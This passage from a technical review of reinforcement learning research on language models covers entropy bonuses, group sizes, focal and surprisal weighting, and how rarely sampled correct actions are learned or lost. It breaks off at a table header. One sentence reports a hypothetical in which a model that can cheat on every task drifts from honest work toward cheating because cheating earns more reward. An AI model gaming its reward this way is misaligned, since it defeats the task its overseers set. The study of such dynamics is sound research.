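Too few samples of the optimal action would explain the pattern more directly. Suppose the bonus slows the policy's commitment to actions it has already found. With ten or fifteen optimal actions, the learner at first samples one every 40 to 60 batches, so a modest delay gives it several more chances. With only one optimal action, a delay of 50 batches would add less than a one-in-ten chance of sampling it. The bonus would then help in the easier versions and make no visible difference in the hardest one.

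This delay matters because of the actions worth 0.2. At the start the average reward is close to 0, so an optimal action has about five times the advantage of a 0.2 action, and its logit rises faster unless the 0.2 action is more than five times as likely. Usually at least one of the 500 favoured 0.2 actions is that likely. The most likely of them typically starts with a logit of about 4. In the median run it is about 20 times as likely as a lone optimal action, so its logit rises about four times as fast.

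If the 0.2 actions are the favoured ones, an optimal action has the fastest-rising logit at the start in roughly 68 percent of runs with fifteen optimal actions, 56 percent with ten, 35 percent with five and 9 percent with one. In the remaining runs, even the exact gradient would usually concentrate on a 0.2 action first, which is the same lock-in as in the three-action example. Optimal actions stop leading in most runs somewhere between ten and five optimal actions, about where Shen reports that the ordinary bonus stops helping. This match may be a coincidence, and it depends on the ambiguous detail in the description. If the 0.2 actions are ordinary ones, the shares are 98, 96, 84 and 35 percent, and a suboptimal action would usually lead at the start only when there is a single optimal action.

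Either way, the bonus is a weak defence against lock-in, which it can delay but not prevent. It works like an extra reward of −λ ln π for an action of probability π. With λ = 0.0007, an action with a probability of 0.00001 receives an extra 0.008, far less than the 0.2 that the competing actions earn. If the learner never found an optimal action, the objective with the bonus would still be highest when practically all the probability was spread evenly among the actions that earn 0.2.

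The length of the delay depends on the implementation. If the learner averaged the gradient over each batch and applied the learning rate of 0.02 directly, even a typical run with fifteen optimal actions would take about half a million updates to get past its slow start. Learning in a much shorter run would require larger steps, for example from summing the gradient over the batch or from an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each logit's gradient by its recent size. Shen's description of the toy does not name an optimiser. Adam could also make a small bonus affect early training much more than its coefficient suggests, because the bonus may be the main source of gradient for an action that the learner has not sampled. The policy that maximises the objective would stay the same.

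*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* has since offered a third account, which tries to reconcile studies that recommend raising entropy with others that recommend lowering it. It attributes the effect of entropy to the difference between the distributions of successful and failed samples. In Shen's toy problem, that difference is undefined until a sample succeeds, so it could matter only from then on.

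In Shen's test, with 100,000 actions and a nearly uniform start, a tuned entropy bonus stopped helping as the optimal actions became rarer, while a bonus restricted to the most likely actions still helped. The cause is unclear from this test because reducing the number of optimal actions both made the bias term slightly larger and cut the initial success probability by a factor of up to 15. Shen does not report how often each run sampled an optimal action, which would help separate the two effects.

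A small change to the test could distinguish the two explanations. A lone optimal action with a starting logit of about 4.2 would have an initial success probability of 0.0004, the same as the fifteen optimal actions together. At a coefficient of 0.0005, its bias term would still be 0.0058, compared with 0.0044 for fifteen. If the ordinary bonus helped again, the lack of samples would be the better explanation. Another version could keep all fifteen optimal actions but lower their logits by 2.7, so that together they were as hard to find as the lone action in the original test. If the bonus still helped, the number of optimal actions would itself matter, as Shen's account requires.

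## October 2025 to mid-2026: group size and the weight of rare successes

In Shen's test, success was rare because very few actions were optimal. The next two simulators have thousands of correct actions, so success is common and the learner finds a correct action almost at once, but each correct action is rare. These simulators measure how many of the correct actions keep their probability during training.

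### Ten thousand correct tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, had a language model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with groups of 16 attempts per problem. In *BroRL*, they proposed sampling hundreds of attempts instead, and first tested the idea in a simulator of a single token choice.

The simulator has 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn −1. Each run lasts 1,000 updates, with group sizes from 4 to 51,200. The learner subtracts the group's mean reward and updates the logits with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001.

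All logits start at 0, or the experimenter can "seed" the policy by setting the correct tokens' logits to 3 and one "anchor" token's to 5. The settings determine how common success is at the start:

| | All logits 0 | Seeded |
|---|---|---|
| All correct tokens together | 7.8% | 63% |
| One ordinary correct token | 0.0008% | 0.006% |
| Anchor token | 0.0008% | 0.047% |
| Groups of four with both a success and a failure | 28% | 82% |

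From either starting point, even the smallest groups soon produce a useful update. But in Shen's hardest version, the first optimal sample took about 580 batches of 64.

Liu and colleagues also derived how one update changes Q, the total probability of all correct tokens. For a step size of η and a group of N samples, the change is approximately

(η/N) × [(R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S(QV − (1 − Q)U)].

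R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens in the sample, and U and V are the corresponding sums for the correct and incorrect tokens not in the sample. S is the sum of each sampled token's probability times its reward.

The first term comes from the sampled correct tokens, which gain probability from incorrect ones. The second comes from the sampled incorrect tokens, whose lost probability goes partly to correct ones. Neither term can be negative. The last term covers the unsampled tokens. When S is positive, the update lowers all their logits, which reduces Q if the unsampled correct tokens have large enough probabilities.

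Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, two incorrect tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a group of two contains the 0.4 and 0.3 tokens. Then S is 0.1, and the three terms are 0.0576, 0.0594 and −0.0010. The total probability of correct tokens rises, but the correct token outside the group loses probability because the update lowers its logit and the other correct token becomes more likely.

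Larger groups miss fewer tokens. In a group of N samples, a token with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N on average to the sums for missed tokens. From the seeded start, a group of 512 misses any given ordinary correct token 97 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a group of 51,200.

In the simulations, larger groups raised Q faster and increased the share of correct tokens that gained probability. Some correct tokens lost probability with small groups, but none did with the largest groups.

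But the runs also differ greatly in how many samples they use. A thousand updates take 4,000 samples with groups of four and 51 million with groups of 51,200. The smallest run could therefore have sampled at most 4,000 of the 10,000 correct tokens. For a fixed number of samples, groups of four would allow 12,800 times as many updates as groups of 51,200, but the simulator runs do not include that comparison. The language-model experiments compared group sizes using equal compute, and groups of 512 did slightly better than groups of 16.

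### A loss that counts probability twice

The simulator's printed loss also treats rare tokens differently from the ordinary policy gradient. The learner maximises the average, over the sampled tokens, of

(reward − group mean) × π(a).

The ordinary policy gradient uses ln π(a) where this loss uses π(a). Since the derivative of π(a) is π(a) times the derivative of ln π(a), this loss multiplies each sampled token's contribution to the gradient by an extra factor of the token's probability. The learner already seldom samples a rare token, and this loss also makes the update smaller when it does.

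In the seeded start, the anchor is 7.4 times as likely as any other correct token. The ordinary policy gradient therefore reinforces it 7.4 times as much on average. With the printed loss, each sample of the anchor also has 7.4 times the weight, so the anchor is reinforced about 55 times as much on average.

This loss favours concentration even without sampling noise. With a fixed baseline b, its average update follows the gradient of

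½ Σ (r(a) − b) π(a)².

If b is below the reward for a correct token, spreading a given amount of probability over many correct tokens gives a lower value than putting it all on one. The average reward, which the ordinary policy gradient maximises, does not depend on how that probability is divided among the correct tokens.

The loss also changes what happens to tokens outside the sample. With the ordinary policy gradient and a group-mean baseline, the centred rewards sum to zero, so a missed token's logit does not move. A missed correct token can still lose probability, but only because other tokens gain it. The printed loss first multiplies each centred reward by a probability, so the sum is no longer zero. When the sampled correct tokens are more likely than the sampled incorrect ones, as in the seeded start, the update lowers the logits of missed tokens.

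Liu and colleagues describe their loss as in the style of TRPO, an earlier policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. TRPO divides π(a) by the probability the token had when the learner sampled it, which cancels the extra factor. The simulator's description omits this division, and so does the appendix to *BroRL*, which derives the equation for Q from the undivided loss. The omission is therefore not a misprint, though the code may still differ from the printed loss.

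How much AdamW's rescaling reduces the difference depends on a small constant, usually 10^−8, in the number by which it divides each gradient. From the seeded start and with very large groups, the printed loss gives the anchor an average gradient of about 1.5 × 10^−7 and each other correct token about 1.2 × 10^−9. With the usual constant, AdamW would move the anchor's logit at 94 percent of the learning rate and the other correct tokens' logits at about 10 percent. With a much smaller constant, they would all move at nearly the same speed. The description of the simulator gives the learning rate but not this constant.

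### Updates that miss a rare answer

*F-GRPO* (2026) asks how often training learns from a group that lacks a particular rare answer. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is correct and τ the chance that it gives the rare correct answer. The chance that a group of N attempts changes the policy but misses the rare answer is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no attempt gives the rare answer. The other two terms remove groups in which every attempt is correct or every attempt is wrong, because those groups produce no update. The table applies the formula to an answer that makes up a tenth of all successes, and to one ordinary correct token in the seeded simulator.

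| Group size | μ = 0.5, τ = 0.05 | One token in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 47% |
| 8 | 66% | 97% |
| 32 | 19% | 99.8% |
| 512 | almost 0 | 97% |
| 51,200 | 0 | 4% |
| 131,072 | 0 | 0.03% |

The chance peaks at an intermediate group size, 5 in the first case and about 19 in the second. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. *F-GRPO* uses this pattern to reconcile earlier studies that recommended groups of two with others that recommended very large groups.

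Missing an answer once does little harm, because the next group may contain it, but the harm builds up if training keeps reinforcing the same few answers. *F-GRPO* derives an equation showing that the probability of the missed correct tokens can fall while the total probability of correct tokens rises, as in the four-token example.

To test this, *F-GRPO* repeats the NVIDIA simulation from the seeded start with group sizes from 2 to 131,072, averaging four runs for each. To measure retention, it adds up the probability lost by each correct token that has fallen below its starting value, divides by the correct tokens' total starting probability, and subtracts the result from one. This retained share is 1 if no correct token has lost probability, and close to 0 if almost all the probability has moved to a few tokens.

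With small groups, the total probability of correct tokens grew slowly, and most correct tokens kept their probability. With intermediate groups, the total grew, but the share of correct tokens that kept their probability fell sharply. Only groups of 131,072, slightly more than the number of tokens, kept that share near 1 throughout. As in the NVIDIA simulation, every run had the same number of updates, so runs with the smallest groups also used the fewest samples. A run with groups of two draws only 2,000 tokens in total, so it has little opportunity to change the probabilities of the other tokens.

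The learning rate was 0.01, ten times the original 0.001. At the original rate, the simulated policy's entropy started at about 10.8 and was still above 4 after 1,000 updates, even with groups of 65,536. Language models in this kind of training typically have an entropy below 1. The same pattern took 50,000 updates to appear at the original rate.

*F-GRPO* prints the same loss as *BroRL*, including the extra factor of probability. It mentions gradient ascent but does not specify an optimiser. Plain gradient ascent on this loss could not move any logit by more than about 0.01 in 1,000 updates, so the runs almost certainly used AdamW or something similar. But with AdamW's usual constant, the anchor's logit would initially rise about nine times as fast as those of the other correct tokens, and the anchor would dominate before the run ended. That would be inconsistent with the near-perfect retention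 with the largest groups. Either the constant was much smaller, or the code used a loss different from the printed one.

The proposed remedy is a "focal weight", which multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of successes)^γ,

where γ is usually 0.5 or 1. With γ = 1, a group with one success in eight keeps 87.5 percent of its update, and a group with seven successes keeps 12.5 percent. Training therefore puts less effort into problems the model already solves, where *F-GRPO* expects the loss of rare answers to be worst.

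The focal weight reduced the concentration in the simulation. The simulator contains only one problem, so the weight could not move effort from easy problems to hard ones. It could only make updates smaller as successes became more common, much like a falling step size. Slower change in the policy may therefore explain part of the benefit.

A maze test in *F-GRPO* suggests that the weight has other effects. A small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, had to reproduce the one action sequence that counted as correct for each maze, so there were no alternative answers to lose. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO solved 72.2 percent of new mazes on the first attempt and 73.4 percent within 256 attempts. Adding the focal weight with γ = 0.5 raised these figures to 83.4 and 84.0 percent. In both cases, the model had concentrated so much probability on one sequence per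 maze that further attempts barely helped, but with the focal weight that sequence was correct more often.

*F-GRPO* warns against deriving exact group sizes from its theory and does not offer its results as a general rule for choosing one. The formula treats success probabilities as fixed, although they change during training and differ between problems. It does not predict where the ranges begin and end for a language model. In the paper's language-model experiments, the ability to find rare answers was lowest at a group size of about eight, much smaller than the sizes at which the simulator's correct tokens recover.

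### Rich-get-richer dynamics

The probabilities of equally good actions can diverge even when sampling misses none of them. Geodesic shows this in its three-action model by giving two actions the same high reward and the third a lower one. The two good actions always have the same advantage, so under the exact gradient the more likely one gains faster. Its lead keeps growing, and it eventually dominates.

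For good actions a and b, the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π(b) grows at the rate

advantage × (π(a) − π(b)).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) contains what Geodesic believes is the first proof that this ratio always increases. The proof covers any number of options, and an option can be a whole pattern of behaviour instead of a single action.

When the two good actions start equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but sampling noise can still set off the same feedback. Geodesic found that larger groups with a lower learning rate reduced the variation between runs, because the updates were closer to the exact gradient.

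Similar competition can occur between behaviours that earn unequal rewards. Geodesic considers a model that can complete 80 percent of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating starts out rare enough, training first makes honest work dominant, but longer training still moves the policy towards cheating because it earns more.

Geodesic leaves open whether anything qualitatively different happens with more than three actions, and how the number of actions affects how long a worse one can stay dominant. The exact gradient gives part of the answer for equally good actions. With any number of actions, exp(−θ) falls at the same rate for all the equally good ones, so the difference in exp(−θ) between any two of them stays constant.

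Suppose two good actions each have a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, while a third action has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.90. By the time the third action's probability has fallen to 0.01, the good actions have probabilities of 0.915 and 0.075. The split between them has gone from 60/40 to 92/8 without sampling noise.

The effect is stronger in the seeded simulator, where exp(−θ) starts at 0.0067 for the anchor and 0.0498 for the other correct tokens. When the anchor's value has almost reached 0, the others have only fallen to about 0.043, so their logits have risen from 3 to 3.15. The total probability of correct tokens is then only about 67 percent, and nearly all further growth goes to the anchor. With the ordinary policy gradient and a step size of 1, this takes roughly 3,000 updates.

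Even an unlimited group size would therefore not protect the other 9,999 correct tokens indefinitely, because large groups remove the sampling noise but the exact gradient still favours the anchor. The good results for the largest groups in both simulators depend on the length of the runs and on how the optimiser rescales small gradients. If all correct tokens start with the same logit, the exact gradient is the same for all of them, so sampling noise is the only source of imbalance and larger groups reduce it.

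### Weighting rare successes by surprisal

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, changes the weight of each sampled action instead of the group size. The weight depends on the action's surprisal, −ln π(a), which is large for unlikely actions. Osband multiplies surprisal by advantage, calls the product "delight", and multiplies the ordinary update by

1/(1 + exp(−delight)).

This factor, the gate, lies between 0 and 1. The table shows its value for rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5.

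| Sampled action | Probability | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rare success | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Common success | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Common failure | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Rare failure | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The gate does little to common actions except halve their updates. Relative to those updates, it doubles the effect of rare successes and nearly removes the effect of rare failures. Osband argues that the policy already avoids rare failures, so learning to avoid them further has little value.

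Osband first analyses a bandit with one correct action and equally likely incorrect ones. The gate leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but reduces the noise from failures. With 100 actions, a correct action at probability 0.5 and large batches, the gated update's error in direction is about 4 percent of the ordinary policy gradient's. The gated version also learned faster in a simulation with 100 actions and batches of 100. Every update in that simulation had the same length, so the faster learning must have come from better directions.

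How much the gate helps with rare successes depends on the baseline. Suppose a batch of 64 from 100,000 equally likely actions contains one success, and the update is compared with the exact gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, the cosine for the ordinary policy gradient is 0.125, because the update moves the logits of the 63 failed actions as much as the logit of the successful one. The gate raises the cosine to above 0.999. But with the group mean as the baseline, as in GRPO, the cosine is already 0.992 without the gate, because each failure then has a very small advantage. GRPO would therefore gain little from the gate in a single problem of this kind.

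The gate also changes how much weight training gives to each of several problems. With a baseline of 0, the ordinary policy gradient weights each problem by its success probability p, while supervised training on the correct answers weights all problems equally. With the gate, the weight becomes p/(1 + p). Osband proves that the gate brings the update direction closer to that of supervised training, even with unlimited samples. In a test with 100 ten-action problems and exact gradients, the gated version learned faster.

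The gate makes little difference when successes are very rare. The ordinary policy gradient gives a problem with p = 0.9 a weight 9,000 times that of a problem with p = 0.0001. The gate reduces this to about 4,700 times, and it can never reduce such a ratio by more than half.

Osband also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, telling them only whether each guess was right. The gate closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and supervised training. An entropy bonus did worse at every coefficient tried. Small coefficients barely helped, and large ones made the guesses too random. However, random guesses among ten digits are right a tenth of the time, and Osband leaves open how well the method transfers to sparse rewards.

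Weighting sampled actions differently cannot help a policy find its first success. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the update is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the focal weight of 1 or the gate of 0.5. With a larger group, the first success takes fewer updates but no fewer attempts. If one action among 100,000 is optimal, groups of 64 and of 512 both need about 100,000 attempts on average.

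With a fixed baseline above 0, failures do produce updates, and the gate can be a disadvantage. If the baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1, an ordinary update lowers a failed action's logit by about 0.5, so the learner is less likely to repeat it. The gate reduces this change to about 0.0016 when the action is one of 100,000 equally likely ones, so the learner learns almost nothing from its failures.

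### Escaping a worse action

The gate helps more clearly against lock-in. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies policies that have almost settled on a suboptimal action, and traces their slow escape to actions that are even worse. As long as these actions keep some probability, they pull the average reward below that of the dominant action. The dominant action therefore has a positive advantage, and its probability continues to grow.

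Suppose the rewards are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the probabilities are 0.02, 0.94 and 0.04. The average reward is 0.87, so the second-best action has an advantage of 0.03. The table shows how fast the logits of the two better actions change under the exact gradient. The last row shows the limit of an infinitely sharp gate, which ignores every action with a negative advantage.

| Update | Best action | Second-best action |
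|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.0026 | 0.0282 |
| Osband's gate | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| Infinitely sharp gate | 0.0020 | −0.0008 |

Under the ordinary policy gradient, the second-best action's logit rises eleven times as fast as the best action's. Osband's gate makes the two rates almost equal, and the infinitely sharp gate makes the best action's logit rise faster. In the three-action example, the ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape, and the gated version escaped much faster.

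For the infinitely sharp gate, Mei and Osband proved a bound on the time until the best action catches up with the dominant one or the policy leaves the region near it. The bound is

(4K/(Δε)) × ln(probability of the dominant action / probability of the best action),

where K is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the two, and ε is the probability of everything except the dominant action. The theorem requires a small ε, distinct rewards, and a best action that has at least a fraction 1/K of ε.

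The bound depends on the best action's probability only through a logarithm, so making that action ten times rarer adds little. But the bound is proportional to the number of actions. With K = 100,000, Δ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and a best action with probability one in a million, the bound is about 69 million updates at a step size of 1, assuming this ε is small enough for the theorem to apply. The actual escape may be much faster. These results also assume the exact gradient, so they do not include the time spent waiting to sample the best action.

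Mei and Osband's own bandit test varied the reward gap instead of the number of actions. It used three actions and reduced the gap Δ between the best two from 0.5 to 0.01. The ordinary policy gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the gated version's grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ.

Ignoring rare failures can lower the average reward when decisions share weights. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely situations and a single parameter that sets the probability of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and the alternative earns 0. The ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the risky action. Training with the infinitely sharp gate stops at a probability of 1/11, with an average reward of −4.1, and training with Osband's gate stops near 0.116, with an average of −5.2. As the risky action becomes rarer, the gate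 gives less weight to its large loss but still counts its small gain.

This did not happen in their test with a neural network. They first trained a digit classifier for up to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong answer to every image, then trained it with 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The ordinary policy gradient did worse the longer the initial training had lasted, while the gated version reached about the same error each time.

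## July to November 2026: small worlds where the rarity of the right action is set in advance

In a tabular simulator, the experimenter sets the initial success probability by choosing the starting logits. Controlling that probability in a neural network takes more work. Several studies from the second half of 2026 controlled it by choosing which answer earns the reward, by fine-tuning a pretrained model, or by writing the whole pretraining corpus. Because a network shares weights across problems, these studies can also test whether success on one problem helps with another.

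### Eighteen possible passcodes

The smallest of these worlds is ColorButton, the passcode game in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. The player presses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again. Only one of the 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible sequences, the passcode, earns a reward. The game gives no feedback until the third press, so each failure rules out only one sequence, as in a bandit with 18 actions.

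Before training, the model mostly pressed green-blue-red or red-blue-green. GRPO therefore learned the passcode quickly when it was green-blue-red, but never found it in eight updates with groups of 256 when it was red-red-green.

Both runs had 18 actions, so a player who chose uniformly at random would find either passcode in 5.6 percent of attempts and would fail 256 times in a row with a probability of less than one in two million. The model had no successes in eight groups of 256 attempts, which suggests that its own chance was below about 0.15 percent. Pushing this policy towards uniform would have made the passcode much easier to find. In the earlier example of a pretrained model with 100,000 actions, the same push made the optimal action ten times harder to find.

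The two runs differ in group size as well as passcode, so the paper presents them as a diagnostic rather than a controlled comparison. But the failed run had the larger groups, which can only make a success more likely. The paper also leaves open whether GRPO would have learned red-red-green after a first success. A player who kept a list of failed sequences would have needed at most 18 attempts.

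### A key that may have stopped working

ColorButton compares only two starting points. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) varied the rarity of the right action over seven levels and did 1,558 training runs in all.

The models play short text games in which one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit from a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. Each of 39 rules pairs an obstacle with its usual tool. Nine of the rules are for testing and the other 30 are filler. The usual tool works on 80 percent of tries, but in some games the rule has changed, so that the key never opens the chest and the hammer does. The game displays "nothing" after every failure, so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule. Leaving the room in time earns a reward of 1.

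Suppose the rule has changed in 5 percent of games. After k failures with the key, the probability that it has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

If the player has one try left, choosing the hammer gives exactly this probability of winning. Choosing the key gives 0.8 times the probability that the rule has not changed.

| Failures so far | Chance that the key wins | Chance that the hammer wins |
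|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 11% | 87% |

The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated the entire pretraining corpus, nine million games in a simplified language with 108 tokens, using a program they call the Bayesian player. The program tries the key first, and after each failure it switches with a probability equal to its belief that the rule has changed. They trained small language models from scratch on this corpus, most with 10.7 million parameters and others with 1.3 million or 85 million. The models copied the program closely. Of the probability they assigned to the key and the hammer, they put 22 percent on the hammer after one failure and 56 percent after two.

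The next stage trained the models using GRPO without a drift penalty or division by the standard deviation. A standard run made 102,400 attempts over 200 updates, with a limit of four to seven moves per attempt. The limit matters because every attempt could have won with the 20 moves allowed in the corpus, and groups with equal rewards produce no update. Training made the models' choices more consistent. The hammer's share fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two.

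To make the switch rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added games by a second program, the late player, which switches only after four failures, too late to matter during reinforcement learning. The corpus showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures when the Bayesian player produced a tenth of the games, and in 1 of 23,000 when it produced one game in 10,000. The choice is always between the same two tools, so the experiment varies how often the model makes the right choice without changing the number of options. The late player also played the filler rules, because the models could otherwise have learned to switch early from those games.

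### All nine rules or none

The rarity experiment had 210 runs, covering seven levels of rarity, three group sizes and ten base models. A rule counted as learned if the hammer's share after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points. No rule was learned in 138 runs, all nine were learned in 53, and only 19 runs had some but not all of the rules learned.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count a run as having "taken off" if it learns more than half of the nine rules. At the level where the right action was most common, 21 of 30 runs took off. Three levels rarer, 10 of 30 did, and at the three rarest levels (1 decision in 232 or rarer), none of the 90 runs did. Near the boundary the outcome looked random, and the same base model could take off with one group size and fail with another.

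In the runs at the three rarest levels, training also cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that training cannot reward an action the model does not take, while it keeps rewarding the key, which usually works. This differs somewhat from the lock-in in the three-action example, because the hammer is the better action when one try is left after two failures, so the exact gradient for that decision alone would favour it however rare it was. The decline probably comes from sampling, or from shared weights that extend the preference for the key from the first tries, when it is the better action, to the last.

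### Counting successful groups

A group can push the model towards the hammer only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a given problem does both. A group of N attempts then has a 1 − (1 − q)^N chance of at least one such win. Adding up this chance over every group in a run gives D, the expected number of successful groups.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated q from the base model before reinforcement learning began. They added up exact action probabilities, because sampling would almost never show an action with a probability of 1 in 100,000. They then fitted a curve to 400 runs:

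chance of taking off = 1 − exp(−exp(3.47 log₁₀ D − 5.75)).

The chance is about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with about 35, and about nine in ten with 80.

Suppose q is 0.05 wherever the hammer can win, which is close to the most common level of rarity. The hammer can win in only about one problem in 40, because 5 percent of the rules have changed and half of the move limits leave time to fail twice and then switch. The table divides the standard 102,400 attempts into groups of different sizes, and its last column gives the actual results at the most common level.

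| Group size | Groups in which the hammer can win | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of taking off | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 640 | 119 | 99% | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 160 | 90 | 94% | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 40 | 38 | 54% | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 |

Each row has the same expected number of winning attempts, 128, but with groups of 256, all of those wins fall into only ten groups. This is why the number of winning attempts doesn't predict the outcome.

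Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second winner in a group adds little because the group's update already points towards the hammer. The size of the update does not directly support this. If w of N attempts win, their advantages add up to w(1 − w/N), so the total for two winners in a large group is almost twice the total for one. Averaged per attempt, this sum is about a third larger with groups of 256 than with groups of four.

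The optimiser may make extra winners count for less. Because AdamW rescales gradients, a burst of wins in one batch moves the weights less than the same wins spread over many batches. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, has a similar effect. But successful groups remained the best predictor when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues removed clipping or replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. They do not list a run with both changes, so the reason is still unresolved.

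### More budget, more repeats and fewer restarts

At the level of 1 decision in 232, none of the 30 standard runs took off, but 15 of 20 did with groups of four and a budget four or eight times larger. The fitted curve gives an expected 15.1 takeoffs for those 20 runs, but the 400 runs used to fit it appear to include them, so the match is not independent evidence for the curve. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve suggests that half of all runs would take off with about 40 times the standard budget, though nobody has tried this.

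Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to all 10. Takeoff therefore doesn't depend only on the number of distinct problems, but it could still depend only on the number of attempts, which was also eight times as large. Another test kept the number and size of the groups fixed, so the number of attempts stayed the same. Of the 10 runs at each setting, 6 took off when each problem appeared once or 4 times, 8 when it appeared 8 times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 or 64 times. If only the number of attempts mattered, about 6 would have taken off at every setting.

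The count underestimates the effect of repetition because it uses the base model's q throughout, whereas q rises on problems the model practises. After 100 updates, the chance of a winning switch was six times its starting value on problems the model had seen eight times. It was also 2.5 times its starting value on a separate set of problems, so the model was not just memorising. In runs without repeats, the chance on that separate set fell to 0.7 times its starting value.

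Restarts made success less likely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split a fixed budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 separate runs from the base model. At least one run began to improve rapidly for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 seeds respectively.

The fitted curve shows why. It is approximately

1 − exp(−0.0032 × D^1.5).

If taking off depended on a single lucky event, the exponent would be 1 and eight short runs would be as good as one long run. An exponent of 1.5 means that several successes must build on one another, and a restart discards the early ones. If one long run has a 90 percent chance of taking off, the curve gives eight short runs a combined chance of 55 percent. The observed result was lower still. Continuing a run that had failed seemed to do little harm, since 21 of 30 such runs eventually took off.

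Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their tests under the original training recipe and twelve variations, for a total of 910 runs. Under every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems, but the number of successful groups needed varied. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent required two to three times as many as the original recipe. A strong penalty for drift required about one and a half times as many, as did dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, but using both required about as many as using neither. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters.

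The threshold of 35 therefore can't be assumed to apply to other training runs. A single curve fitted across the recipes could predict a left-out recipe only when its settings lay between those of the others.

### What shared weights add

In one run, the policy never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during training, yet the hammer's share for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This could not happen with a tabular policy that has separate logits for each rule, because a rule without a success would produce no updates that favor the hammer.

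Separate logits would also make partial success common. At the threshold, 35 successful groups average about four for each of the nine rules, so the model would learn some rules by chance and miss others. But in 53 of the 72 runs where the model learned anything, it learned all nine rules. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the models represent switching as one general skill, trying the other tool when the usual one fails, and that success on any rule strengthens it. They have not examined the models' internals to test this.

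Shared weights can also carry learning from easy problems to harder ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of letters using known rules. A rule might replace "ae" with "c", or "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce each string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the usual one-step-at-a-time solution on the harder problems.

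The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on problems from only the three easier levels, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Training first strengthened single steps, and valid combinations of successive steps overtook them only after about 12,500 updates. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a hard problem solvable even when the model's measured success rate on it starts at zero, provided that training includes related problems the model can sometimes solve.

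It is harder to predict which related problems help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that a language model could learn to find paths through large branching graphs when they mixed some kinds of smaller graph into its training, but not when they mixed in others.

A model can also be good at each part of a task and still fail to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small pretrained models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts per problem, none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined the two. After GRPO, the two Qwen models were still at zero, while Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6 percent of the problems on the first attempt.

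The difference arose because Gemma could already solve a few of its training problems. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a test set of 150 problems has a 64 percent chance of containing none that the model can solve, which is how Gemma could score zero on the test despite having a small but useful chance of success. Supervised examples gave the other models a similar starting chance. After training on 100 worked examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B started at 6.4 percent, and GRPO raised it to 45.2 percent.

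### The step to larger pretrained models

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* controlled the starting probability of the right action in larger pretrained models. The task was to produce a specific film quotation, and some models were first fine-tuned to make it more likely.

| Model | Success before RL | Success after RL |
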